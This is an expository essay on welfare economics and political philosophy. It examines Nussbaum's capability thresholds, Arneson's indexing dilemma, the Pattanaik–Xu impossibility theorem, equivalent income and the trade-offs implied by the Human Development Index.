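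It is also hard to know in advance which capabilities are fertile. Nussbaum cites an experiment by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner in which well-meaning participants tried to improve a simulated developing society. They typically attacked one serious problem, such as malaria, without considering how insecticides affect farming or how a sudden fall in deaths affects the demand for food. After a few simulated generations, the society was worse off. Nussbaum concludes that planners should keep all their goals in view. That seems right, but the participants failed partly because they couldn't foresee the side effects, and an official looking for the most fertile investment has to foresee them too.

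There is also a danger that a government could keep putting off less fertile capabilities, such as play or contact with nature, if it always spent its money on those that do most to improve others. Nussbaum insists that each of the ten capabilities matters in its own right, including play, which is scarce for women who come home from a job to do all the housework. But she has no rule for how long a government may put a capability off.

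### Can one shortfall absorb the whole budget?

Stein thinks Nussbaum's theory would be ruinously expensive. On his reading, she gives any improvement below a threshold absolute priority over any improvement above it. Yet some people will never be able to live to a normal age, however much is spent, while one more doctor or research project might always improve their chances a little. Stein calls their claims "insatiable entitlements". He quotes Peter Singer's version of the objection, in which a society with only one member below the minimum has to spend everything on that person before it spends anything on improving other people's lives.

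The gains can shrink in practice. Stein cites the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay's account of her daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities. Sesha made wonderful progress in the first five months of an early-intervention programme, but after several years the improvements were minimal.

Governments could avoid the expense by lowering the threshold for people like Sesha. Nussbaum rejects this because it would excuse them too easily from their duties. Her refusal is understandable, given how often governments have called disabled children too expensive to teach, but it leaves her without a limit on the cost.

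Part of the objection is less serious than it looks. Taxes for one person's care may take only what others have above their thresholds, and Nussbaum's thresholds are ample. Even in Singer's case, everyone else would keep good health, an education, time to play and the other capabilities on her list. And as long as many people have shortfalls that a government can fix cheaply, her theory doesn't require it to spend the money on the most expensive cases first. Stein accepts this second point and notes that Nussbaum's own policy advice follows it, since she favours costly special education in rich countries and universal primary schooling in poor ones.

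A defender could go further and define the threshold by what a society has to supply instead of by the result each person reaches. Kelleher (2013) recommends "supply-side sufficientarianism" to capability theorists and finds something close to it in Sen. Nussbaum leans this way when she says that governments owe people only the "social basis" of health. Stein answers that the social basis includes money, so it needs a limit as well, and that a threshold defined by spending would measure resources, not capabilities. He is right that someone has to set the limit. That limit could still refer to capabilities if, for example, a society promised any treatment with a reasonable chance of a substantial gain, but deciding what counts as "reasonable" and "substantial" involves comparing benefits with costs.

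This objection defeats absolute priority but not a very strong priority, which would still forbid a government to neglect a child's schooling in order to give healthy adults better hospitals. Making exceptions also doesn't require an exact rate of exchange. If a million dollars would buy one extra minute of life, the money is better spent elsewhere under any weights a sensible panel would accept.

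### Why should a line matter so much?

The philosopher Richard Arneson denies that justice is satisfied once everyone has "good enough" capabilities. Suppose that the threshold for education is 50, and that Mia has 49 points and Leo has 51. If people below the threshold have absolute priority, one more point for Mia is more important than 30 more points for Leo. But if Mia had started two points higher, her claim would have had no priority. It is hard to see what difference between 49 and 51 points could justify losing that priority.

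Stein quotes a principle that Arneson discusses, under which a society should bring as many people as possible up to the threshold before doing anything else. The principle would favour Carla and Dev, who each gain two years, over Ana, who gains twenty. Nussbaum never adopts it, as Stein points out, but the difficulty with Mia and Leo does apply to her.

The alternative is prioritarianism, which gives gains more weight the worse off the recipient is, without a sudden jump. Mia would then have a slightly stronger claim than Leo to a gain of the same size, which seems about right. But to compare people across all ten capabilities, a prioritarian needs a measure of how badly off each person is overall, which brings back the problem Nussbaum was trying to avoid.

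A good reply to Arneson has to show that life below the threshold is different in kind from life above it. Axelsen and Nielsen, in *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress*, argue that people who don't have enough are under duress, and that inequality between people who do have enough is not unjust. The parents who need their child's wages are under duress, unlike parents choosing between two good schools. *Capabilitarian sufficiency* defends thresholds partly by pointing to the connections between capabilities. Severe hunger ruins a child's schooling and health, whereas a slightly dull diet doesn't. A threshold could mark roughly where a shortfall in one capability stops damaging others.

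Both replies support having a threshold better than they support an exact one. Duress fades gradually as a family's income rises, and so does the damage from hunger. The line is sharp where enough means an equal share, as with votes. For health and most of education, a government may need an exact number for legal purposes, as with the voting age, but it shouldn't treat a person just above the line as having no claim.

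### Does setting a threshold set a weight?

A third objection is that Nussbaum weights the capabilities after all. Stein notes that Nussbaum wants governments to set each threshold "with an eye to the other capabilities" and to avoid utopian levels. So when a country decides how much schooling to guarantee, it has to consider what else the money could buy. Suppose it can afford to guarantee everyone either ten years of school and a clinic within 10 kilometres, or eight years and a clinic within 5 kilometres. If it chooses the first package because it thinks that one is better, it has judged that two extra years of school are worth more than cutting the maximum distance to a clinic by 5 kilometres.

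Stein adds that the thresholds, once set, form a scale of their own. If every threshold is 50, a point of education in life A counts infinitely more than a point of health, because A is below the education threshold and above the health threshold. This is strict priority again, but which capability comes first depends on where the person falls short.

Cost affects where Nussbaum sets each threshold, and so does the comparison between capabilities that cost brings with it. She thinks that if countries ignored cost altogether, tragic conflicts would be everywhere and no amount of ingenuity would resolve them. In 2010, India did something like setting a threshold by dignity alone and leaving money for later, when it made schooling an enforceable right well before it could provide schooling everywhere. Nussbaum approves, but adds that some states had already shown that it was possible.

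Her better reply is that weighing capabilities to set the thresholds is different from weighing them to judge a particular person's life. A legislature weighs them once, in public, for everyone. Afterwards, no official can tell a girl without a school that the new hospital makes up for it. An official could say that under an index that lets a gain in one dimension offset a loss in another. The ban on substitution therefore survives the objection, at least for shortfalls that a society can afford to fix, but Nussbaum can't claim that her approach needs no weights.

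Nussbaum lets each nation set its own thresholds, within limits. Roberts, in *Nussbaum's political liberalism*, examines this position alongside her claim that all nations currently fail to meet their thresholds. The two are hard to reconcile unless the limits are fairly strict, because a government could pass by lowering its thresholds. Nussbaum used to think that Germany's history justified its ban on antisemitic speech, although the same ban would be wrong in the United States. After the struggle in India over Wendy Doniger's book *The Hindus*, she decided that such exceptions were too easy to abuse, and she now wants much the same high threshold for free speech everywhere. She still allows more variation in schooling and health, where a family living far from the nearest clinic may want different thresholds from a family whose daughter is about to finish her eighth year of school.

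## Whose weights should count

The family far from a clinic and the family whose daughter is about to finish school would probably disagree about weights as well as thresholds. An official deciding which family is worse off could apply the same weights to both or judge each family by its own weights. Political philosophers and economists have argued about this choice since the 1970s, and it limits even the comparisons that seemed to need no weights.

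### Rawls's index and Arneson's dilemma

John Rawls faced the aggregation problem because his theory of justice compares people by their shares of primary goods. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, quotes the passage in which Rawls tries to limit the problem. In a just society everyone has equal liberties and fair opportunities, so nobody has to weigh those against income. Better-off groups usually have more of every unequally distributed good, so their ranking is clear. Rawls therefore needs weights only for the least advantaged group, and he would base them on what a representative member of that group would find it rational to prefer.

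Kenneth Arrow objected in 1973 that, if there is more than one primary good, finding the weights is in principle as difficult as comparing people's welfare, the problem Rawls had started with. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm had proposed a basic preference ordering that everyone shares, covering personal characteristics as well as goods. Rawls rejected it because he thought citizens' ideas of a good life were opposed and incommensurable. He may have been right to call the index "a moral and practical problem" rather than an attempt to measure something psychological, but that doesn't determine the weights.

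Richard Arneson turned the objection into a dilemma in 1990. If the index uses the same weights for everyone, it imposes one view of the good life, which philosophers call perfectionism. A poor person whose priorities differ from those of the "representative" poor person can complain that how well off she is is being judged by someone else's values. If each person's own preferences set the weights instead, the index seems to become a measure of preference satisfaction. That is welfarism, which Rawls had introduced primary goods to avoid.

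The dilemma applies equally to functionings. Sen rejects satisfaction as a measure because people get used to hardship, but he also wants the people concerned to have a say in what counts. In *Inequality, income, and well-being*, Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2013) use "preferences" to mean a person's well-informed and well-considered ideas about what makes a good life, which may differ from what that person buys.

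### A circle with two people

Dominance seems to avoid the dilemma because it doesn't depend on the exact weights. Sen uses it to compare different people, as do most theories that compare people by what they have.

Suppose Hana counts health double and Eli counts education double. A life of (8, 4) has 8 points out of ten for health and 4 for education. By Hana's weights, (8, 4) is worth 2 × 8 + 4 = 20 and (4, 8) is worth 16, so she is better off with (8, 4). By Eli's weights the values are the other way round, and he is better off with (4, 8). Now consider four judgements:

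1. Eli with (8.1, 4.1) is better off than Hana with (8, 4), because he has more of both.
2. Hana with (8, 4) is better off than Hana with (4, 8), by her own weights.
3. Hana with (4, 8) is better off than Eli with (3.9, 7.9), because she has more of both.
4. Eli with (3.9, 7.9) is better off than Eli with (8.1, 4.1), by his own weights, which give 19.7 and 16.3.

The judgements form a cycle, so Eli with (8.1, 4.1) would have to be better off than Eli with (8.1, 4.1).

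We can treat the four situations as two people before and after a reform of public services. At the start Hana has (8, 4) and Eli has (8.1, 4.1), so Eli is slightly ahead on both. The reform moves Hana to (4, 8) and Eli to (3.9, 7.9). Hana has lost a good deal by her own weights, and Eli has gained by his. Yet Hana, who started behind, now has more of both, so dominance puts her ahead of Eli.

### The general theorem

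Pattanaik and Xu (2007) showed in *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings* that this conflict is general. They use "minimal relativism" to mean a minimal respect for differences between individuals' values or between communities' norms. The term could apply to a farming village and a city that disagree about schooling, as well as to two individuals.

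A later version, Pattanaik and Xu (2008), in *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions*, divides the features of a situation into two groups. Core attributes, such as health and education, are the items on the list. Ancillary attributes are everything else that might matter, such as whose life it is. The theorem concerns four conditions:

- **Dominance.** A situation with more of a core attribute and no less of any other is at least as good, whatever the ancillary attributes.
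- **Context-dependence.** For at least one pair of core combinations, the ranking depends on the ancillary attributes. Hana's and Eli's opposite rankings of (8, 4) and (4, 8) are an example.
- **Continuity.** If one situation is better than another, it stays better after a small enough loss of a core attribute, or after a small enough gain for the other.
- **Transitivity.** If one situation is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

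No ranking satisfies all four. Let a and b be Hana's lives with (8, 4) and (4, 8), and let c and d be Eli's lives with the same two combinations, respectively. Write ≻ for "better than" and ≽ for "at least as good as". Context-dependence gives a ≻ b and d ≻ c. By continuity, we can lower health and education slightly in a to get a′ with a′ ≻ b, and in d to get d′ with d′ ≻ c. Eli's c now has more of both than Hana's a′, so c ≽ a′ by dominance. Likewise, Hana's b has more of both than Eli's d′, so b ≽ d′. Then a′ ≻ b ≽ d′ ≻ c ≽ a′, which violates transitivity.

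The result rests on fairly weak assumptions. Hana and Eli need to disagree about only one pair of situations, so their values could be almost identical. Only one core attribute has to vary continuously, and for the others researchers need to know only how the levels are ordered. If a dominating situation always counts as better, and not just as at least as good, then "better than" doesn't have to be fully transitive, as long as it never runs in a circle. Pattanaik and Xu also extend the result to attributes that are good only up to a point, such as calories up to 2,500 a day, though this requires a somewhat stronger form of continuity.

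The same problem can arise when one person compares goods. In an example of Caspar Hare's, a car buyer gives more weight to comfort when comparing two Mercedes and more weight to style when comparing two Bentleys. If he also insists that a car with more comfort and more style is always better, his preferences can't be both transitive and continuous. Any weights that depend on something outside the list create this problem, so an assessor who gave health more weight for the old than for the young would face it too.

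Fleurbaey proves that the same conflict arises when we compare capability sets instead of single lives, even though Hana and Eli could then choose different lives from the same set. Suppose one set offers (8, 4) or anything less, and another offers (4, 8) or anything less. Hana would do better with the first and Eli with the second, and making either set slightly larger or smaller produces the same circle. Fleurbaey grants that an ill-suited set is less bad than an ill-suited life, because it leaves some choice, but he sees no reason to deny people a say in the shape of their opportunities. Pattanaik and Xu (2024), in *Multidimensional Well-Being, Deprivation and Inequality*, find a similar conflict in comparisons of people's freedom.

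### Why unranked pairs do not help

Sen's intersection approach asserts only the rankings on which all admissible weights agree. In *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, Brun and Tungodden (2004) show that even these limited rankings are incompatible with the Pareto principle unless everyone has identical preferences. The principle says that a change is an improvement if everyone is better off by their own preferences.

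Tungodden and Vallentyne explain the conflict in *Liberal Resourcism*. All the admissible weights are positive, so a person who has more of everything than another ranks higher under all of them. The intersection approach therefore includes dominance between people, and it ranks Eli's (8.1, 4.1) above Hana's (8, 4) and Hana's (4, 8) above Eli's (3.9, 7.9). Anyone who also accepts that Hana and Eli are each better off with the life they prefer is left with four judgements that form a cycle.

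The intersection approach leaves many other pairs unranked, such as Hana with (8, 4) and Eli with (4, 8). None of those pairs is part of the circle, so leaving them unranked cannot break it. The theorem does not assume that the ranking is complete. An incomplete ranking avoids the circle only if it omits one of the four judgements, and then it fails to satisfy either dominance between people or respect for someone's own weights.

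On its own, with one set of admissible weights for everybody, the intersection approach is consistent, but it does not respect people's own weights. If Hana's and Eli's weights are both admissible, (8, 4) and (4, 8) are unranked no matter who has them. If an official can give Hana (8, 4) and Eli (4, 8), or the reverse, both prefer the first arrangement, but the official cannot say that it makes either of them better off. Sen wrote in 1992 that the approach "can indeed take us quite a distance". Tungodden and Vallentyne reply that it goes too far in comparisons between people.

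They would give up dominance between people, and they support this with a good example. One person has 100 oranges and 1 apple, and cares almost only about apples. Another has 99 oranges and no apples, and cares almost only about oranges. The first has more of both fruits, but it is hard to believe that she is better off, because she has very little of what matters to her. Two people with the same list of functionings can also differ in how much they have of what matters to them, though less starkly.

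Tungodden and Vallentyne then ask which comparisons remain if we neither use common weights nor measure satisfaction. Dominance can still rank people with identical preferences, and it can be adapted to people whose preferences are mirror images. Hana counts health exactly as Eli counts education, so on these scales Hana with (8, 4) and Eli with (4, 8) are equally well off, and Eli with (5, 9) is better off than either. The ranking doesn't cover people whose preferences are neither identical nor mirror images. Few people's preferences mirror each other, and some preferences can't be mirrored. For example, leisure has an upper limit and income doesn't, so one person's leisure can't play quite the same role as another's income. Tungodden and Vallentyne admit that such an incomplete ranking may be of little use to a theory of justice.

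### Fleurbaey's third way

John Roemer suggested in 1996 that an index could follow people's preferences without measuring their welfare. Fleurbaey shows how, starting from three requirements on comparisons between people:

- The index agrees with each person's own ranking of the lives she could have.
- It uses only the order in which people rank lives, and not how satisfied they are.
- It depends only on how people value the lives they actually have, and not on how they value any other life.

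An index that meets all three requirements has to rate everyone as equally well off. If only the order counts, any numbers that rise with Hana's ranking describe her preferences equally well, so the number for her present life means nothing until we compare it with the numbers for other lives. Common weights don't follow people's own rankings, and measures of satisfaction use more than the order. Arneson's dilemma is therefore real for anyone who refuses to look beyond people's actual lives, but Fleurbaey sees no good reason for that restriction.

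He asks instead how people rank their own lives against a fixed point of comparison. Suppose Hana would rather have an equal share of society's resources than what she has now, while Eli would rather keep what he has. We could then argue that Hana is worse off than Eli without having to find out which of them is happier.

To build a simple index of this kind, we find the life with equal scores for health and education that a person considers exactly as good as her own. Hana's weights give (8, 4) a value of 20, the same as a life with 6.67 in both dimensions. The table ranks the four situations from the circle.

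| Person and life | Equally good life by the person's own weights |
|---|---|
| Hana with (8, 4) | 6.67 in both |
| Eli with (3.9, 7.9) | 6.57 in both |
| Eli with (8.1, 4.1) | 5.43 in both |
| Hana with (4, 8) | 5.33 in both |

The ranking is complete and has no cycles. Hana and Eli are each better off with the life they prefer, but the ranking reverses both dominance comparisons. Hana with (8, 4) ranks above Eli with (8.1, 4.1), even though he has more of both, because a life with good health and little education suits her and not him.

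Dominance still holds among the lives used for comparison, so anyone with (7, 7) is better off than anyone with (6, 6), whatever their preferences. Fleurbaey proves that an index following everybody's preferences can keep dominance between people only on a "thin" set of lives like this one, in which one of any two lives has at least as much of everything as the other. He also shows that keeping that much dominance, together with continuity, requires this approach rather than a measure of satisfaction.

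### Equivalent income

The best-known version uses income as the scale. A person's equivalent income is the income that would leave her exactly as well off as she is now, by her own preferences, if everything else in her life were at a reference level such as full health. Let y be her income and x her situation in the other dimensions, and let x̃ be the reference level. Her equivalent income y* is the solution of

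(y, x) ~ (y*, x̃)

where ~ means that she finds the two lives equally good. It follows that y* is her actual income minus the most she would pay to move from x to x̃. The Dutch survey described earlier measured well-being in this way.

Suppose Hana now has €30,000 a year and a health score of 6, and would give up €3,000 a year for each extra point of health. Eli has €28,000 and a health score of 5, and would give up €1,000 a point. If the reference is full health, at 10 points:

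- Hana's equivalent income is 30,000 − 4 × 3,000 = €18,000.
- Eli's equivalent income is 28,000 − 5 × 1,000 = €23,000.

Hana counts as worse off than Eli even though she has more money and better health. Decancq and colleagues accept this result because poor health is a much greater loss to someone who cares a great deal about it. They keep dominance only for people who are all at the reference level. If Hana and Eli were both in full health, the one with the higher income would be better off, regardless of their views about health.

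To calculate equivalent incomes, researchers have to find out what people would give up. They can learn little about the value of health from market choices, because people don't choose most illnesses. They can ask people directly in surveys, as was done in Marseille, but economists disagree sharply about whether the answers are reliable. One critic described the results of such surveys as ranging from dubious to hopeless. Decancq and colleagues think that questions about health are among the less doubtful, because most people have some experience of being well, whereas few have thought about what they would pay to save a particular whale.

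Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson raised a different objection in 1988, about what governments would do with the measure. People often become willing to pay more for health as their income rises. If Hana received €1,000 and would then pay €700 more for full health, her equivalent income would rise by only €300. The equivalent income of someone already healthy would rise by the full €1,000. A government that gives only moderate priority to the worse off might therefore take money from Hana and give it to someone healthier and better off. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, report that only absolute priority for the worst off rules out every transfer of this kind. They also report the reply that such transfers need not always be wrong, since money may do less for the person who needs health. That reply is more persuasive when the government offers Hana treatment instead.

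### Choosing the reference

Who is worse off can depend on the reference level. If the reference for health were 5 points, Hana's equivalent income would be €33,000, because she would want €3,000 to make up for losing a point. Eli is already at 5 points, so his would be €28,000. Hana has the higher equivalent income if the reference is below 7.5 points, and Eli does if it is above.

Decancq and colleagues propose that the reference should be a situation in which we would be content to compare people by income alone. Full health passes this test because, if two people are well, one has no claim to extra money just because she would mind being ill more than the other. A health score of 5 fails because, if Hana and Eli both had that score and €28,000, they would count as equally well off, although Hana would pay €15,000 to be healthy and Eli only €5,000.

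A reference is harder to choose for other dimensions. Some people would like to work long hours and others as little as possible, so no single amount of leisure seems normal to everyone. Decancq and colleagues suggest giving each person her own reference in such cases. There is no natural reference for something people always want more of, and Decancq and colleagues call the practical solutions, such as using the median, rather ad hoc.

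Tungodden and Vallentyne object that a fixed reference cannot be neutral between different ideas of the good life. If the points of comparison have equal scores for health and education, Hana with (8, 4) and Eli with (4, 8) tie, as mirror images should. If the points instead have twice as much health as education, Hana's life is equivalent to (8, 4) and Eli's to (10, 5), so Eli is better off, although nothing about either of them has changed. Choosing a reference is therefore a value judgement, though a more limited one than choosing common weights, because it never overrules anyone's ranking of her own possible lives.

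An assessor who doesn't want to choose a reference can ask which comparisons hold for all of them. In *Non-parametric well-being comparisons*, Decancq and Nys (2018) develop a robust criterion of this kind that also works when people's preferences are incomplete. In the example, Hana and Eli are unranked because their order changes at a reference of 7.5 points. If Hana's income were above €35,000, she would be better off than Eli for every reference from 0 to 10. This approach resembles Sen's rule for weights, but it doesn't cause the circle because it compares people by their own preferences throughout.

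### Incomplete and adapted preferences

Eli may not know what full health would be worth to him. Decancq and colleagues expect people to be less sure of their preferences about lives further from their own, and someone who has been ill since birth has never had to weigh money against health while healthy. This is a difficulty for equivalent income, because the sickest people's lives are the furthest from full health.

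When people can value their health only within a range, Marc Fleurbaey and Erik Schokkaert give equivalent income an upper and a lower bound. If Eli can say only that a point of health is worth between €1,000 and €3,000 to him, his equivalent income lies between €13,000 and €23,000. On their strict rule, one person is better off than another only if the first person's lower bound exceeds the second's upper bound. Hana's €18,000 falls inside Eli's range, so the rule does not rank them. An official who worries more about overlooking someone very badly off could compare the lower bounds and help Eli first. The drawback, as in the Dutch survey, is that people can then rank at the bottom merely because they are unsure.

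Preferences that people have adapted to deprivation cause a deeper problem. How content someone is differs from which trade-offs she would accept. Decancq and colleagues cite studies of people who lost limbs and later reported good levels of satisfaction again, but still said they would prefer not to be disabled. Their contentment had adapted without their preferences changing. Equivalent income ignores contentment, so it would still count the disability as a loss.

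This holds even if researchers estimate the preferences from answers about satisfaction. They divide the satisfaction gained from an extra point of health by the satisfaction gained from an extra euro. If Eli has learned to be cheerful and reports two more points of satisfaction whatever happens, both gains stay the same, and so does their ratio. Sen's complaint about measuring well-being by satisfaction therefore doesn't count against equivalent income when only contentment has changed.

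Adaptation to hardship does matter when it changes the trade-offs a person would make. Suppose Eli would pay only €1,000 for a point of health because he has never known good health and expects nothing from doctors. After a year of successful treatment, he would pay €3,000. Judged by his new values, his equivalent income before treatment would have been €13,000, not €23,000. The official used his earlier preferences, and so ranked him above Hana because illness had lowered his expectations.

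Adler and Decancq would "launder" preferences before using them, replacing them with those people would have if they were well informed and reasoned consistently. They leave open what exactly this involves. If laundering goes too far, it brings back common weights, because an official can always say that people who disagree with her would think differently if they knew more. A low value on health is not proof of adaptation, since a mountaineer may understand the risks and still prefer the mountains.

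It seems safer to correct Eli's weights only when there is evidence about Eli, for instance that he changes his mind once he learns what treatment can do, or that people with the same illness usually do. Public discussion can reveal such evidence, but it can't establish what Eli himself would conclude.

Theorists also disagree about who should bear the consequences of a preference. Rawls and the philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people should take responsibility for their own aims. Arneson, Roemer and others reply that upbringing and social pressure form many preferences, and that nobody is responsible for those. Rawls and Dworkin have a good case against someone who wants compensation for a taste for expensive wine, but their view is much less attractive when it implies that a lack of schooling is only a small loss to a woman brought up to think that girls don't need school.

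### What each way out costs

**Common weights** preserve dominance, continuity and transitivity, and they don't require investigating people's preferences. With equal weights, the four situations in the circle average 6.1, 6, 6 and 5.9, starting with Eli's (8.1, 4.1). Hana's improvement from (4, 8) to (8, 4) therefore leaves her score at 6. Sakamoto (2018), in *Equity Criteria Based on the Dominance Principle and Individual Preferences*, points out that common weights can overrule a unanimous view. In his example, one person has 4 units of food spending, 1 of education spending and 0.8 of health, and another has 2.5, 2 and 1. The totals are 5.8 and 5.5, so the first person ranks higher, although everyone in the society might prefer the second combination.

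Sakamoto's remedy is to use one ranking for everyone that respects unanimous preferences. One of his methods values each combination at the lowest figure that anybody would give it. With equal scores as the points of comparison again, (8, 4) is worth 6.67 to Hana and 5.33 to Eli, so it counts as 5.33 for both. The situations in the circle then score 5.43, 5.33, 5.33 and 5.23. Dominance holds, and the method never contradicts a unanimous preference. But Hana still gains nothing from getting the life she prefers, because the method uses Eli's lower valuation of it. This improves on weights that nobody holds, but it doesn't answer Arneson's complaint about imposing other people's values.

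**Limiting dominance** lets people's own weights count in full. Fleurbaey's approach applies dominance only to the reference lives and can still produce a complete ordering, but it requires choosing a reference and collecting far more information. Pattanaik and Xu also consider a weaker form of dominance that applies only between the very well off and the very badly off. For example, it might apply only when one person has at least 8 in both dimensions and another has at most 3 in both. Everyone who values both dimensions prefers any life in the top group to any life in the bottom group, so personal preferences can never rank a bottom life above a top one, and no circle can form. This would identify people in severe deprivation without surveying their preferences, but it leaves Hana and Eli unranked in all the examples above.

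**Giving up continuity** allows personal weights only a very small role. An official could rank people by the sum of their scores and use their own weights only to break ties, which would formally satisfy context-dependence. Hana would then count as better off with (8, 4) than with (4, 8), as she thinks she is, because both add up to 12 and her weights break the tie. But she would count as better off with (4, 8.1) than with (8, 4), however strongly she disagreed, because the extra tenth of a point in education makes the sum higher.

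**Giving up transitivity** lets the official keep all four judgements, even though they form a circle. She can still say who is ahead at any one moment. But accepting the circle would defeat the purpose of the comparison, because she could no longer say whether a reform has helped the person who is worse off. Each of the four situations is worse than another in the circle.

That leaves common weights and limited dominance as the serious candidates, and the better choice depends on what the official is deciding. A town choosing between building a clinic and a school must use one set of weights, because Hana and Eli will share whichever it builds. When a government offers help to one person at a time, it can ask what that person would give up for better health, and it needs a better reason than administrative convenience to overrule her answer.

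## Indices in use and what their weights imply

Governments and international agencies usually apply one set of weights to everyone. The best-known case is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It combines health, education and income into a score between 0 and 1.

### The case for a single number

Mahbub ul Haq, the Pakistani economist who founded the *Human Development Report*, wanted an index that could displace national product. Sen doubted that such a crude summary deserved prominence. As Sen recalled in the 1999 edition of the report, Haq agreed that the index would be crude, but expected people to look respectfully at tables of separate figures and then go back to national product because it was convenient. He wanted a measure with "the same level of vulgarity" as national product that better reflected how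 people live. Sen helped him build it and later conceded that Haq had been right.

The index still gets the attention Haq hoped for. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) reported that the world's HDI rose by 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 per year before 2020. The next day, Xinhua made the slowdown its headline in *Global human development progress hits historic low* (2026), which would have been hard to do with thirty tables.

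A total also helps with monitoring. If a country's schools improve while its hospitals get worse, separate figures don't show whether things are better overall. But a total can hide such opposing changes. For a country with an HDI of 0.75, a life expectancy of 73 and an income of $20,000 per head (roughly the world average), a rise of 0.001 in the index could mean about eleven more weeks of life expectancy or about 2 per cent more income. If income rose by that much and life expectancy fell by eleven weeks, the index would not change.

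The third argument is that a formula exposes value judgements to criticism. An official who decides by overall impression also weighs health against income, but nobody can calculate the weights. *Counting What Counts* (2026), a report to the UN Secretary-General by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, also notes that building an index forces people to make their priorities explicit. This works only if someone calculates the trade-offs the formula implies, which UNDP left to critics of its reports.

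### How the HDI turns three scores into one

UNDP first converts each measurement into a score between 0 and 1. For life expectancy LE, schooling S and national income per head Y:

- I_LE = (LE − LE_min) / (LE_max − LE_min)
- I_S = (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min)
- I_Y = (ln Y − ln Y_min) / (ln Y_max − ln Y_min)

The minimum and maximum are fixed bounds. Income enters as a logarithm, so an extra dollar counts for less in a richer country. *Augmented Human Development* explains that extra income adds less to people's capabilities as income rises. Income is included partly as a stand-in for everything people value besides health and knowledge.

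Until 2010, the HDI was the arithmetic mean of the three scores, and since then it has been the geometric mean:

- Old HDI = (I_LE + I_S + I_Y) / 3
- New HDI = (I_LE × I_S × I_Y)^(1/3)

UNDP made the change so that a high score in one dimension would no longer make up fully for a low score in another.

### The price of a year of life

Any index that combines health with income puts a price on a year of life. In the HDI, this is the extra income per head that keeps the index constant when life expectancy falls by a year. It equals the slope of the index in life expectancy divided by its slope in income. For the two versions, this gives:

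- Old price = Y × (ln Y_max − ln Y_min) / (LE_max − LE_min)
- New price = Y × (ln Y − ln Y_min) / (LE − LE_min)

Under the old Human Development Index, with bounds of 25 and 85 years for life expectancy and $100 and $40,000 for income, an extra year of life expectancy was worth about a tenth of a country's annual income per person. In the new formula, the upper bounds cancel out, and the value of an extra year depends on how far the country's life expectancy and income are above their lower bounds. That value falls towards zero as income approaches its lower bound.

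In 2010, Zimbabwe's income per head was $176, very close to the lower bound of $163, and its life expectancy was 47 years against a lower bound of 20. The implied price of an extra year of life was therefore 176 × ln(176/163) / 27, or about 50 cents. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated this price for every country and put it at $0.51 in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest price was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although the richest country's income was only 460 times the poorest's. Zimbabwe's HDI would have risen if its government had raised income by 52 cents per person through a policy that cut life expectancy by a year.

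Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found that the new version of the index values an extra year of schooling at many times its economic return.

Francisco Rodriguez, defending the HDI on UNDP's behalf, argued that it was incorrect even to calculate such prices. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodriguez had also praised the new formula for limiting how far one dimension can substitute for another, which is a claim about trade-offs. That reply seems decisive. The price of 51 cents follows from a formula that UNDP chose for its treatment of uneven development, not for the prices it implied.

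The lower bound on income explains much of the Zimbabwean figure. With a bound of $100, which UNDP has since adopted, the implied value of a year of life would have been about $3.70. The pattern is milder under the current lower bounds, but it remains. A year of life is worth about $58, or 6 per cent of income, in a country with an income of $1,000 per head and a life expectancy of 60, and about $6,200, or 10 per cent, in a country with $60,000 per head and a life expectancy of 82.

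Ravallion prefers an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which applies a curve to each score separately and averages the results. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's indices do have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produce less sensible rankings. The article therefore looks for a formula that avoids both faults.

An index whose weights imply strange trade-offs can still rank countries sensibly, because health, education and income tend to rise together. Foster and colleagues found that no choice of weights could reverse the order of about 70 per cent of country pairs in the 2004 data. The trade-offs matter when a policy raises one of the three and lowers another, for instance when a government cuts clinics to pay for a power station.

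### Is an extra year worth less in a poor country?

The economist Sudhir Anand has a different objection to the new formula. In *Recasting Human Development Measures*, Anand (2018) says he thinks it violates the principle that everyone has the same claim to life. An extra year of life expectancy (LE) used to add about 0.0056 to the HDI in every country. It now adds HDI / (3 × (LE − 20)), which depends on income and schooling as well. The extra year adds 0.0038 in a poor country with an HDI of 0.4 and a life expectancy of 55, but 0.0048 in a rich country with an HDI of 0.9 and a life expectancy of 82. Anand wants UNDP to go back to the arithmetic mean.

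Anand also disputes UNDP's claim that the geometric mean ensures that changes in any dimension show up in the index. With scores of 0.5 for life expectancy, 0.4 for schooling and 0 for income, the new HDI is zero. If the life expectancy score rises to 0.8, the new HDI stays at zero, whereas the old HDI would rise from 0.3 to 0.4. Zimbabwe came close to this case. Its HDI of 0.14 was the lowest in the world, and the Democratic Republic of Congo had the next lowest, at 0.24. Because the index takes a cube root, Zimbabwe would have had to raise its life expectancy score about fivefold to catch up through health alone. Anand cites Ravallion's calculation that this would have required a life expectancy of 154 years.

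Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, defends the new formula by separating how well a country is doing from how urgently it needs help. Anyone would rather spend an extra year in comfort than in poverty, so the year should add more to the score of a country where life is better. That doesn't make saving lives there more important, unless the aim is to maximise the sum of all countries' scores. A global evaluation could give priority to countries with low scores, for example by adding up the logarithms of the HDIs. The extra year would then add 0.0095 in the poor country and 0.0054 in the rich one, almost twice as much where life expectancy is lower. UNDP publishes no such evaluation, and Fleurbaey admits that readers may mistake the list of country scores for one.

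He also thinks it may be reasonable for a score of zero to cancel out all the other scores, as long as zero represents a catastrophic condition. Having no formal schooling is not catastrophic, because people who can't read may still have rich lives. He suggests adding a constant to the years of schooling to reflect what children learn at home.

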